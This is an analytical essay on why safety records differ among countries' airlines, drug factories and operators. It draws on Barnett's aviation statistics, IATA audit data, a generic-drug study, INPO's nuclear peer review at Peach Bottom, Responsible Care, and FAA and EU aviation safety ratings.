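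Comparisons are more reliable when the groups are fixed in advance, because the gap can't then come from sorting countries by their accident records. *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (Barnett, 2010) divided countries mainly by how rich and industrialised they were. In 2000–2007 the death risk per flight was 1 in 14 million in the richest group, 1 in 2 million in a middle group and 1 in 800,000 in the rest. *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) applied the same groups to flights in 2008–2012 and found that the poorest group's risk was 33 times the richest group's. Wealth is only a rough stand-in for care.

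The middle group's record is much less stable. In 2000–2007 its risk per flight was seven times that of the richest countries. INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010) quotes Barnett's tentative explanation that these countries had grown richer without a matching change in culture, including their deference to authority. (In a cockpit, deference might stop a co-pilot from challenging the captain.) But in 2008–2012 the middle group's risk per boarding was only 1.1 times the richest group's, and South Korean airlines had no passenger deaths. *World Airline Safety* (Barnett 2015) added 2013 and 2014, which raised the ratio to more than three. Malaysia Airlines had lost two airliners in 2014 with everyone on board. By 2018–2022 the gap had vanished again, and a handful of crashes explains these swings better than culture does.

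Even the match at 1 in 80 million depends on the choice of years. The two safer tiers had 153 deaths between them, 123 of them in a single China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, their combined risk would have been about 1 in 400 million. In June 2025, a crash in India, which is in the second tier, killed 241 people on board an Air India plane. The two tiers together had about 12 billion boardings in 2018–2022. Even if all of those boardings had been in the second tier, 241 deaths would have put its risk at 1 in 50 million.

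### When rich and poor countries' airlines fly the same routes

Country averages cannot show whether accidents result from badly run airlines or dangerous places to fly, because most airlines fly mainly in their home country. When Barnett assigned each accident to the country where it happened instead of the airline's home country, the results were nearly identical.

Routes between rich and poor countries are more informative. Airlines from both ends fly them in the same weather, to the same runways and under the same air traffic controllers. Barnett and Wang compared these flights with others for 1987–1996:

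| Scheduled jet flights, 1987–1996 | Death risk per flight |
|---|---|
| Domestic, in rich countries | 1 in 8 million |
| International, between rich countries | 1 in 5 million |
| Between rich and poor countries, on rich countries' airlines | 1 in 600,000 |
| Between rich and poor countries, on poor countries' airlines | 1 in 600,000 |
| Domestic, in poor countries | 1 in 500,000 |
| International, between poor countries | 1 in 400,000 |

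According to Barnett, the risk in 2000–2014 on routes between rich countries and other countries was 1 in 2 million for rich countries' airlines and 1 in 2.5 million for the others. A traveller from Paris to Karachi therefore had no statistical reason to prefer the French airline to the Pakistani one. Barnett calls it an ecological fallacy to assume that a group's average applies to every member in every setting.

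The poor countries' airlines that fly between poor and rich countries are probably their best ones. Few small domestic carriers fly to rich countries, and a market access rule may keep out some that would like to. This selection could explain why these airlines did as well as their competitors, but not why rich countries' airlines had about eight times their usual international risk on the same routes. Airports, air traffic control or terrain must account for much of that increase.

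The comparison is based on few crashes. When each crash is weighted by the proportion of passengers who died, rich countries' airlines had the equivalent of 4.0 total losses in an estimated 2.5 million flights, and the others had 5.0 in 3 million. Numbers this small are compatible with poor countries' airlines being anything from a fifth to five times as dangerous as rich countries' airlines. Barnett and Wang also had to estimate the number of flights, using every fifth page of an airline timetable for one week in June 1992.

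Among airlines from the same country, real differences in safety are usually too small to detect. In 1987–1996, the risk of death on USAir was five times that on the other large American airlines, but these airlines together had only 15 fatal accidents. If they had all been equally safe, there would still have been an 11% chance that one of them would have as large a share of the accidents as USAir did. In the previous decade USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others', and from 1997 to early 2000 it had no deaths on domestic flights, so its place in a ranking by crashes would have changed sharply from one period to the next. Fifteen accidents are also too few to prove that these airlines were equally careful.

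### Airlines with and without an audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents more than 370 airlines, keeps a register of carriers that have passed its safety audit of how they manage their operations. The register is useful because it sorts airlines by safety practice rather than by wealth or past crashes. This holds only if IATA classifies each airline by its status on the day of the accident.

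In 2025, carriers on the register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and other carriers had 2.55. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives rates of 0.92 and 2.40 for 2021–2025, so the ratio is fairly steady at about 2.6.

Most of these accidents kill nobody. IATA counts an event as an accident if someone dies, or if the aircraft suffers major structural damage that costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. In 2025 a hard landing by Aer Lingus, a scraped tail at Cathay Pacific and the crash of an Angara Airlines turboprop that killed 48 people in Russia each counted as one accident.

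IATA also publishes a fatality risk, which is close to Barnett and Wang's *Q*. It adds up the proportion of people on board who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights, so a small aircraft counts as much as a large one. Carriers off the register made about 21% of all flights in 2025. Whether they did most of the harm depends on what one counts:

| Measure for 2025 | Share from carriers off the register |
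|---|---|
| Accidents of all kinds | 41% |
| Fatality risk (accidents weighted by the proportion of people on board who died) | about 56% |
| Deaths on board | at most 39% |

The share of deaths is low because 241 of the year's 394 deaths on board were on a flight by Air India, an IATA member. Another 64 people died on PSA Airlines flight 5342, an American regional jet that collided with a helicopter in Washington. These two crashes caused over 77% of the deaths on board, so a ranking of airlines by deaths in 2025 would mostly reflect them.

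The year before was misleading in a different way. In 2024 IATA members had a fatality risk of 0.08 per million flights, worse than the world figure of 0.06, while carriers off the register had 0.00. Over the five years to 2025, members had 0.03 and the world 0.12. These averages imply that non-members made little more than a quarter of the flights but had roughly four-fifths of the fatality risk, and that their rate was around twelve times the members' rate. (Membership and the register overlap without being the same: about 344 of the 450 registered carriers are members.)

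The twelvefold gap in fatality risk is far wider than the gap in accidents of all kinds, probably because good airlines also have hard landings and scraped tails. Barnett and Wang had already warned against using minor accidents to predict deaths. Among major American airlines in the early 1990s, those with more non-fatal accidents had slightly fewer deaths, if anything. Fatality figures measure what matters more directly but are much less certain, because the five-year world total amounts to only about 20 aircraft lost with everyone on board.

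#### Aircraft, airports and self-selection

Carriers on the register fly mostly jets, while those not on it rely mainly on turboprops, propeller aircraft that tend to make short flights to smaller airports. Over five years, turboprops had 3.70 accidents per million flights and jets had 0.98. The United States had a similar gap in 1987–1996, although the large airlines owned or worked with most of the commuter carriers. The risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 2 million on small commuter aircraft and 1 in 7 million on jets.

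However, aircraft type does not fully explain the difference between members and non-members. Among jets, IATA members had a five-year fatality risk of 0.02, compared with 0.04 worldwide. Among turboprops, the figures were 0.17 and 0.77. The worldwide figures include IATA members, so the gaps between members and non-members are wider than these.

Airlines also choose whether to apply for the audit. One that expects to fail has little reason to apply, and one that can afford the audit can probably also afford newer aircraft and better training. The gap therefore does not measure how much auditing improves safety. IATA's *2025 Annual Safety Report* presents it as evidence that global safety frameworks are effective, but the figures cannot support that much, and IATA runs the audit itself. Self-selection matters much less for the claim that less careful airlines have higher accident rates, because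 if careful airlines are the ones that apply, the register still identifies them before any accident happens.

Regional averages differ far more than the audit figures do, from 0.18 accidents per million flights in North Asia to 9.37 in Africa. Aircraft type explains part of Africa's high rate. About 44% of its flights seem to be on turboprops, and at the world's average rates for each aircraft type, that mix would produce 2.2 accidents per million flights. Africa's actual rate is more than four times as high.

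Airports also account for some of the difference in accident rates, because even a very careful airline may have to use a runway with hazards beside it. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents worldwide in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal.

But accident rates also differ greatly among airlines within Africa. In 2025, African airlines that belong to IATA had 1.60 accidents per million flights, while the region's other airlines had 22.62. The members made about 70% of the region's flights and had one of its seven accidents. If every African flight had been equally risky, the members would have had less than a 1% chance of so few accidents. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the place affects risk more than the airline does. Both results may be right, because most of the weakest carriers don't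 fly the routes that Barnett and Wang studied, and non-members' turboprops probably use airstrips where large jets never land.

#### Missing reports and rare crashes

Investigations could help to separate an airline's faults from an airport's, but many never produce a report. States completed 78% of the required reports on North American accidents in 2019–2023, but only 19% of those on African ones. Known crashes without a report are still counted, but their causes remain unexplained. Where investigation is this weak, some damaged aircraft are probably missing from IATA's statistics, so Africa's true accident rate may be higher than 9.37.

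Deaths are harder to hide, but there may be too few to compare. African jets had the highest jet accident rate of any region in 2021–2025 and a fatality risk of zero. They made only around 2.5 million flights in those years, so even ten times the world's risk would mean only one expected total loss. In the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, turboprops went from no accidents in 2024 to four in 2025, which raised their accident rate from zero to 65 per million flights.

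### The same drug from different countries

Drug factories can be compared more closely than airlines because plants in different countries often make the same product. *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compares generic drugs made in India with equivalent ones made in the United States. The FDA, the American drug regulator, does not disclose which plant makes which drug, but the researchers found plant identifiers in a public database of drug labels. They used each drug's approval number to link it to reports of harm in the FDA's adverse event database.

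The researchers matched drugs exactly on active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration, so an oral tablet could be compared only with another oral tablet containing the same ingredient. The sample included 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them made in India, and 1,159 from advanced economies, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025) reports that the data covered drugs sold in the United States between 2009 and 2018.

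The researchers counted only reports of serious outcomes, such as hospitalisation, disability and death. After they adjusted for the volume sold and other factors, the Indian-made drugs had 54% more of these reports. Drugs that had been on the market for years accounted for the whole difference. Competition drives down the price of such drugs, which gives manufacturers a stronger reason to save on ingredients, equipment and staff.

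Ball (2025), one of the researchers, explains in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* why they matched the drugs. A drug can be faulty because of its design or its manufacture. Matched drugs have equivalent designs, so manufacture is the most likely reason for a difference between them. Ball adds that the researchers did not count recalls because recalls depend partly on a firm's own decision.

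The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug makers, rejected the study. In ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics* (2025), it objected that the FDA's database cannot prove that a drug caused an event, may contain several reports of the same event, and does not record how many people took each drug. The last objection is the weakest, because the researchers adjusted for sales.

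Reporting bias is a more serious problem, because some errors in the database may depend on the country. A pharmacist who distrusts Indian medicines might be quicker to report a bad reaction to one. In an experiment Ball describes, both consumers and pharmacists strongly preferred American-made drugs when a label showed only the country of manufacture. Ball correctly replies that random errors would tend to hide a difference between countries rather than create one, but errors caused by such distrust would not be random.

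This bias could arise only if the people reporting knew where the drug came from. The researchers say this information is hard to find, though the Alliance says in a statement quoted by Deccan Herald that packs sold in the United States carry the full manufacturing address. If so, its objection about bias is more plausible. But general distrust of Indian drugs should also increase reports about newer generics, and the researchers found no such gap among those drugs. Cost-cutting on older drugs fits the pattern better, although the study did not observe it directly.

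The results may also be out of date. Dinesh Thakur, a public health activist who defended the study to ThePrint, said it covered one of the worst periods for Indian manufacturers, when the FDA blocked dozens of their plants from exporting to the United States. The Alliance says the share of FDA inspections of Indian companies ending in the worst grade fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, slightly below the global figure of 14%. Those grades may make the plants look better than they are, because the FDA has usually given Indian plants weeks or months of notice. In a working paper, Ball and colleagues found that the odds of the worst grade were about three and a half times as high when inspectors arrived unannounced at the same Indian plants.

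The 54% difference is much smaller than the 36.5-fold gap between countries' airlines, but it probably understates the difference in manufacturing, because many serious reactions come from the drug itself and would happen even with a perfectly made tablet. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if 90 of every 100 reports about American-made drugs were unavoidable in this way, poor manufacturing would account for the other 10. If 90 of the corresponding 154 reports about Indian-made drugs were also unavoidable, poor manufacturing would account for 64, more than six times as many.

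The study also doesn't rank individual operators. John Gray, another of the researchers, told the Kelley School of Business that there are good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the United States. A comparison of plants might well find wider gaps than a comparison of countries. The FDA already has quality risk scores for individual plants, and Ball wants it to turn them into ratings on drug labels. Researchers could also use the scores to compare plants.

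## Peer pressure in nuclear power and chemicals

For decades, American nuclear plants have received the kind of safety grade that Ball wants for drug factories, but the public never sees it. An industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), inspects each plant with help from other power companies' engineers, then tells all the companies' chief executives how every plant did. The American chemical industry responded to Bhopal with a gentler programme, Responsible Care, in which companies at first assessed themselves. The two programmes are a good test of when careful operators can raise the standards of careless ones without the state forcing them to.

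### Why one company's accident hurts the others

Companies don't usually spend money on making their competitors better, but American nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island, because their managers realised that an accident at any American plant would affect all of them. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Rees took the theme of *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of the industry's recovery, from this remark.

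Outsiders can rarely tell a safe reactor or chemical plant from a dangerous one, so after a disaster they distrust the whole industry, and governments often write new rules for all of it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett (a management scholar, not the airline statistician) and Andrew King compare this shared reputation to a fishery that many boats use. King, Barnett and Michael Lenox had earlier called it a reputation commons. One careless company can ruin it for the rest, so careful companies have a reason to police the others. But each company is also tempted to free-ride by saving money on safety and relying on the good name that others pay for.

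Barnett and King estimated how much the companies had at stake. They looked at 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 in which someone was hurt or killed, and followed the share prices of other chemical companies for five days after each one. An average accident lowered the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and by about 1.1% in the five years after it. Bhopal was not among the 92, so the larger drop was a reaction to much smaller accidents by investors who now feared worse.

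The company responsible for an average accident lost about 1.4% of its value. Suppose that ten companies of equal size make the same chemicals, and that an accident at one of them hurts the others as much as Bhopal hurt other chemical companies. Each of the other nine would lose 1.1% of its value. Together they would lose 9.9% of one company's value, about seven times the loss at the company that had the accident. A company that cares only about its own shareholders would therefore ignore seven-eighths of the investors' losses when it decides how much to spend on prevention, so the other nine have good reason to make it spend more.

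However, the companies can protect their reputation either by having fewer accidents or by persuading the public to worry less about the accidents they have. The theory predicts that companies will cooperate, but not which of these they will choose.

### How INPO works

American utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes in detail how INPO worked at the time, because the commission wanted offshore drillers to copy it.

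INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched maintenance work and tested the control-room staff in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes. Inspectors from other utilities also took home ideas for their own plants.

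INPO graded each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At a conference every November, its president showed the chief executives every plant's grade in a private room. About 40% of plants had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1.

The private meeting gets the attention of people who might otherwise leave safety to their staff. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

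INPO's judgements also have financial consequences. American reactor owners insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own jointly. The insurer could look at plants' grades at INPO's office, and it charged well-rated plants less. It also required customers to belong to INPO or show that they had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried the second option.

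The federal regulator, the NRC, backs up this peer pressure. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. In return, the NRC relies on INPO for some of its work, such as checking utilities' training programmes. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's. INPO can also match the industry's salaries, which a government agency usually cannot, so it can more easily hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

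The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and that it depends on the industry for its money. This criticism is hard to assess because INPO keeps its grades secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with what later happened at each plant. Managers are probably franker with inspectors who will not publish what they find, but testing the rate claim requires a ranking like INPO's, made before any accident.

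### Peach Bottom

One set of grades did become public. INPO spent more than three years trying to get Philadelphia Electric to improve how it ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that the plant was getting worse, and they told the chief executive. A year later they gave it a grade of 5. In April 1986, after operators made an error with the control rods, Pate went to Philadelphia to complain that the company had not trained them on similar errors at other plants. INPO existed partly to make utilities learn from such precursors. The NRC was also criticising the company's managers, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November. By then INPO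 had raised the grade to 4.

Meanwhile, operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make its control-room staff more professional, and the staff resented it. The engineers reported what they saw to the company's managers, without result, so they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company's own investigation then heard allegations that almost every control-room operator had at some time been asleep or inattentive. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

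*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the Peach Bottom shutdown, but Pate's own chronology attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), by the NRC's senior official, similarly says the order followed the early stages of the NRC's own investigation. According to the chapter, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for 15 months after INPO first gave it a 5.

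INPO had more influence over what came next. Philadelphia Electric wanted to restart the reactors and at first blamed the operators. In August 1987, INPO told a board committee that the company's approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September, it gave the plant another rating of 5. When its inspectors reported their findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

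In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but put most of the responsibility on headquarters. Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but nobody in the corporate organisation had. Pate asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Austin wrote in a covering note dated 29 January that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, and several other executives lost their jobs. That year the NRC fined the company more than it had ever fined a utility (NRC, 1988).

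The case is good evidence that peers can recognise a less careful operator before it has an accident. INPO saw the decline more than two years before the shutdown and correctly traced it to management. But private persuasion achieved little in that time. The executives left only after the NRC had closed the plant. By then the company was losing money, and INPO could put its case to the board and to outsiders with power over it. INPO's visitors also missed the worst of the behaviour, which people working every shift could hardly avoid seeing.

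Philadelphia Electric defended itself by pointing to the good ratings of Limerick, its other nuclear plant. Pate replied that new plants generally did well because utilities sent their best people to them. As at Bhopal and Institute, one company had two plants of very different quality, but Pate thought the worse one was more representative of the company.

### Has INPO made reactors safer?

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors were running about 60% of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. According to Camacho, modelling by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

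It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* makes the same point about self-regulation in concentrated industries. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study chemicals partly because many chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care.

The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, as INPO was starting work. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and almost half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power at market prices. These companies earned nothing from an idle reactor, and owners of many reactors could move their best managers and methods from one to another. The sales came too late to explain the gains in the 1998 study, but they probably explain part of the rise to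 90%.

These figures also measure something that utilities wanted anyway. Jeff Place, an executive vice-president at INPO, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Peer pressure is easiest to apply when the careless company will save money by giving in. A higher sea wall costs a lot and will probably never be needed, so INPO's success in preventing shutdowns is weaker evidence that its methods would get a wall built.

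### The same model abroad

Chernobyl convinced operators in other countries that they too depended on each other's safety, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Like INPO, it sends teams of visiting operators to inspect plants and circulates reports of what has gone wrong. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, which covers plants in countries including Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. In Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place says INPO staff run programmes at WANO's London office and help its Paris centre, which took on many plants when several utilities left the Moscow centre because of the war in Ukraine.

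WANO's members have as much reason to worry about each other as American utilities do. The Fukushima accident ended hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and pushed Germany into closing its reactors. Yet TEPCO belonged to WANO before 2011, and peer review did not get it to protect its plant.

Visiting operators are good at noticing poor maintenance, weak training or a badly run control room. The danger at Fukushima came from the height of the ground and the position of the generators, which the Japanese regulator had accepted decades earlier. The staff could not have made either safer, however well they ran the plant. Before the accident, WANO's reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant, but it widened them afterwards to cover severe accidents, emergency planning and some aspects of design.

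Reviewers might have learned of TEPCO's 2008 tsunami estimate if they had asked which safety questions the company was still studying. WANO could also have compared its members' flood defences, as Lipscy's team did after the accident, but that would have been different from watching people work.

WANO would also have had trouble making TEPCO act. At Peach Bottom, INPO could turn to the NRC, but Japan's regulator was not independent. International networks exist to pass on warnings like the Blayais flood, but no foreign operator could require TEPCO to act on it. WANO keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot check what its inspectors told TEPCO.

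### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices covering areas such as pollution, emergency planning and process safety. Every member of the association had to take part.

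The codes did not set performance targets. A company had to have a programme for reducing its waste, for example, but could choose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association, which at the time of the study had never expelled a company for falling short. One of the association's board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

To find out whether it worked, King and Lenox used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. They covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

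The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, which fits the idea that they had the most reputation to lose. They also polluted more than similar companies that didn't join. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox suspected that some companies were using the programme to hide poor performance, because membership made them look like everyone else.

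This result is less damning than it sounds, partly because emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left. Members might also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more honestly. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members clean up faster.

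Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to deal with the fact that companies choose whether to join. If those that expect trouble cutting pollution are keener to join, the programme will look worse than it is. The researchers therefore looked for pressures that would push a company to join but would not directly affect the plant they were studying. Strict local regulation of a company's plant in New Jersey, for instance, makes membership cheaper for the company, since it has to clean up there anyway. This should not by itself change what its plant in Louisiana emits. Comparing the Louisiana plants of companies with and without such pressure elsewhere helps to isolate the effect of membership. (The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it easier to clean up another.)

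In the earlier version of their paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress.

The programme looks better on accidents, which are more relevant here than routine pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. This may be partly because a company pays for much of the damage from its own explosions but very little of the damage from its legal emissions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, the same researchers put the losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion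 to $5 billion a year, so a code that helps managers avoid such losses is useful even if nobody enforces it.

Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after it began, an average accident at one company did almost no harm to the share prices of others. The time since the Bhopal disaster did not explain the change, so fading memories were not the only reason. Accidents at member companies became less harmful to the share prices of both members and non-members. Barnett and King think openness was responsible. Members gave thousands of plant tours and helped each other respond to emergencies, so an accident was less likely to make people fear something worse.

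This was a success for the companies but a mixed one for people living near their plants. If the public trusts an industry whose emissions are no lower than they would otherwise have been, its members have less reason to reduce them. *Changing Business as Usual* warned oil companies against this problem when it recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, and argued that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby group, should not run it. INPO is separate from the nuclear industry's lobby group, but the association that ran Responsible Care also lobbied for the chemical industry in Washington.

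King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders, such as the NRC in INPO's case. The chemical industry moved partway towards this. From 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, every company in Responsible Care had to be certified by an independent auditor. The data behind the disappointing pollution results end in 2001 or earlier, so they are not evidence against the stricter programme. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, but he is not a neutral judge of that. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that researchers were still sharply divided over whether voluntary programmes reduce pollution at all.

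### Reactor startups in 2026

INPO developed among a small, stable group of utilities that mostly did not compete with each other. It now has to deal with dozens of new companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, that want to build unfamiliar types of reactor. In 2025 the US Department of Energy began a pilot programme for such reactors, and President Trump set a target of starting chain reactions in them by 4 July 2026. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies taking part, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

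Of the other eight companies, Oklo hoped to join INPO as early as 2026, and Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said that they might join. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without answering the question, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. An adviser to Aalo said that it was too early to commit, because INPO's model might not suit small reactors and the NRC had not yet decided how it would oversee them. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, said that newcomers want to make money, have never seen INPO improve a plant's output, and tend to regard it as more red tape.

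Secrecy is another obstacle. Old utilities could discuss their reactors freely because they had bought them from the same few suppliers. A startup's design may be its main asset, and investors may not want competitors' engineers inspecting it. Place acknowledges the problem, and INPO has been signing confidentiality agreements so it can at least begin talks with these companies.

Place's main argument is still that nuclear companies are hostages of each other, because a serious accident at any reactor would hurt the whole industry. This is a strong argument for a utility with a dozen reactors earning money, but a weaker one for a startup that has no reactor yet and may run out of cash before it has one. INPO has therefore also offered practical help. It has set up a committee where newcomers can say what they need, and is adapting its training programmes for companies that want to run their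 own plants. It also points to its experience with a new type of gas-cooled reactor in China.

INPO has had more success outside the pilot programme. By April, 11 reactor suppliers had joined, including younger companies such as TerraPower, X-energy and NuScale Power, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven others. Place said INPO was in contact with most of the leading companies, and that the few it had not spoken to included some in the pilot.

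A company that stays out of INPO is not necessarily careless. Many of these companies had only designs on paper, so they had no control room to inspect, and a very small reactor contains much less radioactive material than a large one. But the pressures that worked on Philadelphia Electric are weaker on these companies. The Department of Energy authorises the reactors in the pilot programme, and Place told Gallier in January that INPO had not yet decided what role it would play there. The NRC was planning fewer inspections of existing power plants, which Nieh justified by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

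Two pressures may still bring the newcomers into INPO, whether or not these startups care about the rest of the industry's reputation. Those that apply for an ordinary NRC licence will have to meet the NRC's training rule, which utilities do through INPO. Insurers also consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

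## Inspection and market access in aviation, shipping and medicines

The NRC had the power to close Peach Bottom, which INPO lacked. A regulator cannot close an airline, shipping company or drug factory in another country, but it can keep the operator's aircraft, ships or medicines out until they meet its safety standard. Such market access rules give a careful country some influence over operators it does not govern, as long as they want to do business there.

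### How other countries judge an airline

Each country certifies and inspects its own airlines, and other countries normally accept the certificates. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards, but a country with too few inspectors may not enforce them. Three programmes look for such countries and their airlines:

| | United States, from 1992 | ICAO, from 1999 | European Union, from 2006 |
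|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the verdict | National regulators | National regulators and accident investigators | Airlines, singly or a whole country at once |
| Usual trigger | An airline applies to fly to the United States, or the FAA suspects a lapse | A planned audit, with countries chosen partly by risk | Evidence of serious safety faults |
| Penalty | No new flights to the United States | A low score or a warning, but no ban | A ban or restrictions in the EU |

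Under its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the FAA usually sends a small team, including inspectors and a lawyer, to spend a week with the foreign regulator. The team works through a checklist covering eight elements of oversight, such as aviation law, staff training, surveillance of airlines and the correction of safety problems. Failing on one element puts the country in Category 2. Its airlines can then keep their existing US flights but cannot add more, and an airline with none cannot start. The same limits apply to codeshares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights.

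The auditors assess countries using 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. ICAO cannot ban an airline, but governments that can do so may act on its findings.

The EU Air Safety List covers airlines whether or not they serve Europe (Pillsbury, *India's Aviation Safety Rating Downgrade*). Its 48th update, in June 2026, removed all the airlines certified in Kyrgyzstan and added Air Express Algeria, where EU experts had found serious shortcomings (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). After the update, 154 airlines remained banned (Euronews, *EU Air Safety List update*, 2026). The list also identifies 16 countries whose national oversight the EU faults (The Times of Central Asia, *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban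 Lifted After Two Decades*, 2026).

Half of the Europeans in a survey published with the update knew about the list of banned airlines, but only 12% checked it before flying. This matters mainly outside the EU, for example to a tourist booking a domestic flight on another continent, because banned airlines cannot fly within the EU. Only 8% of respondents said they would still book with a listed airline, although people may be less strict when the alternative is a long bus journey.

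### What a bad rating costs

In November 2019 the FAA downgraded Malaysia's air safety rating because of problems with the country's regulator. Malaysia Airlines had passed IATA's safety audit, but it could no longer open routes to the United States. In *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021) compared six downgraded countries with twelve others over 1994–2018 and estimated that a downgrade reduced air passenger numbers by 22.7%. From this they predicted that Malaysia would lose 0.06% of its GDP and about 2,500 jobs.

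The 22.7% estimate is very uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from a 42% fall to a 3% rise. The published equation also does not account for permanent differences between countries. Since the comparison group includes the United States, Germany and Japan, some of the apparent effect may only reflect that people in richer countries fly more. Air travel in Malaysia collapsed in the pandemic a few months after the downgrade, so nobody could check the prediction.

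The effects of the two penalties are easier to separate in the Philippines. Sarmidi and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Manuela and Vera, which found that the FAA's downgrade had little effect on Philippine aviation, but that the EU ban that followed in 2010 cut tourist arrivals, spending and length of stay. The study estimated the country's losses at about $450 million a year in 2008–2012, or 16% of its tourism receipts, while the airlines' own short-term loss was only about $14 million. Most of the cost therefore fell on businesses, such as hotels, that had nothing to do with aircraft maintenance. This seems unfair to them, but it gives a government a strong reason to pay for better inspectors.

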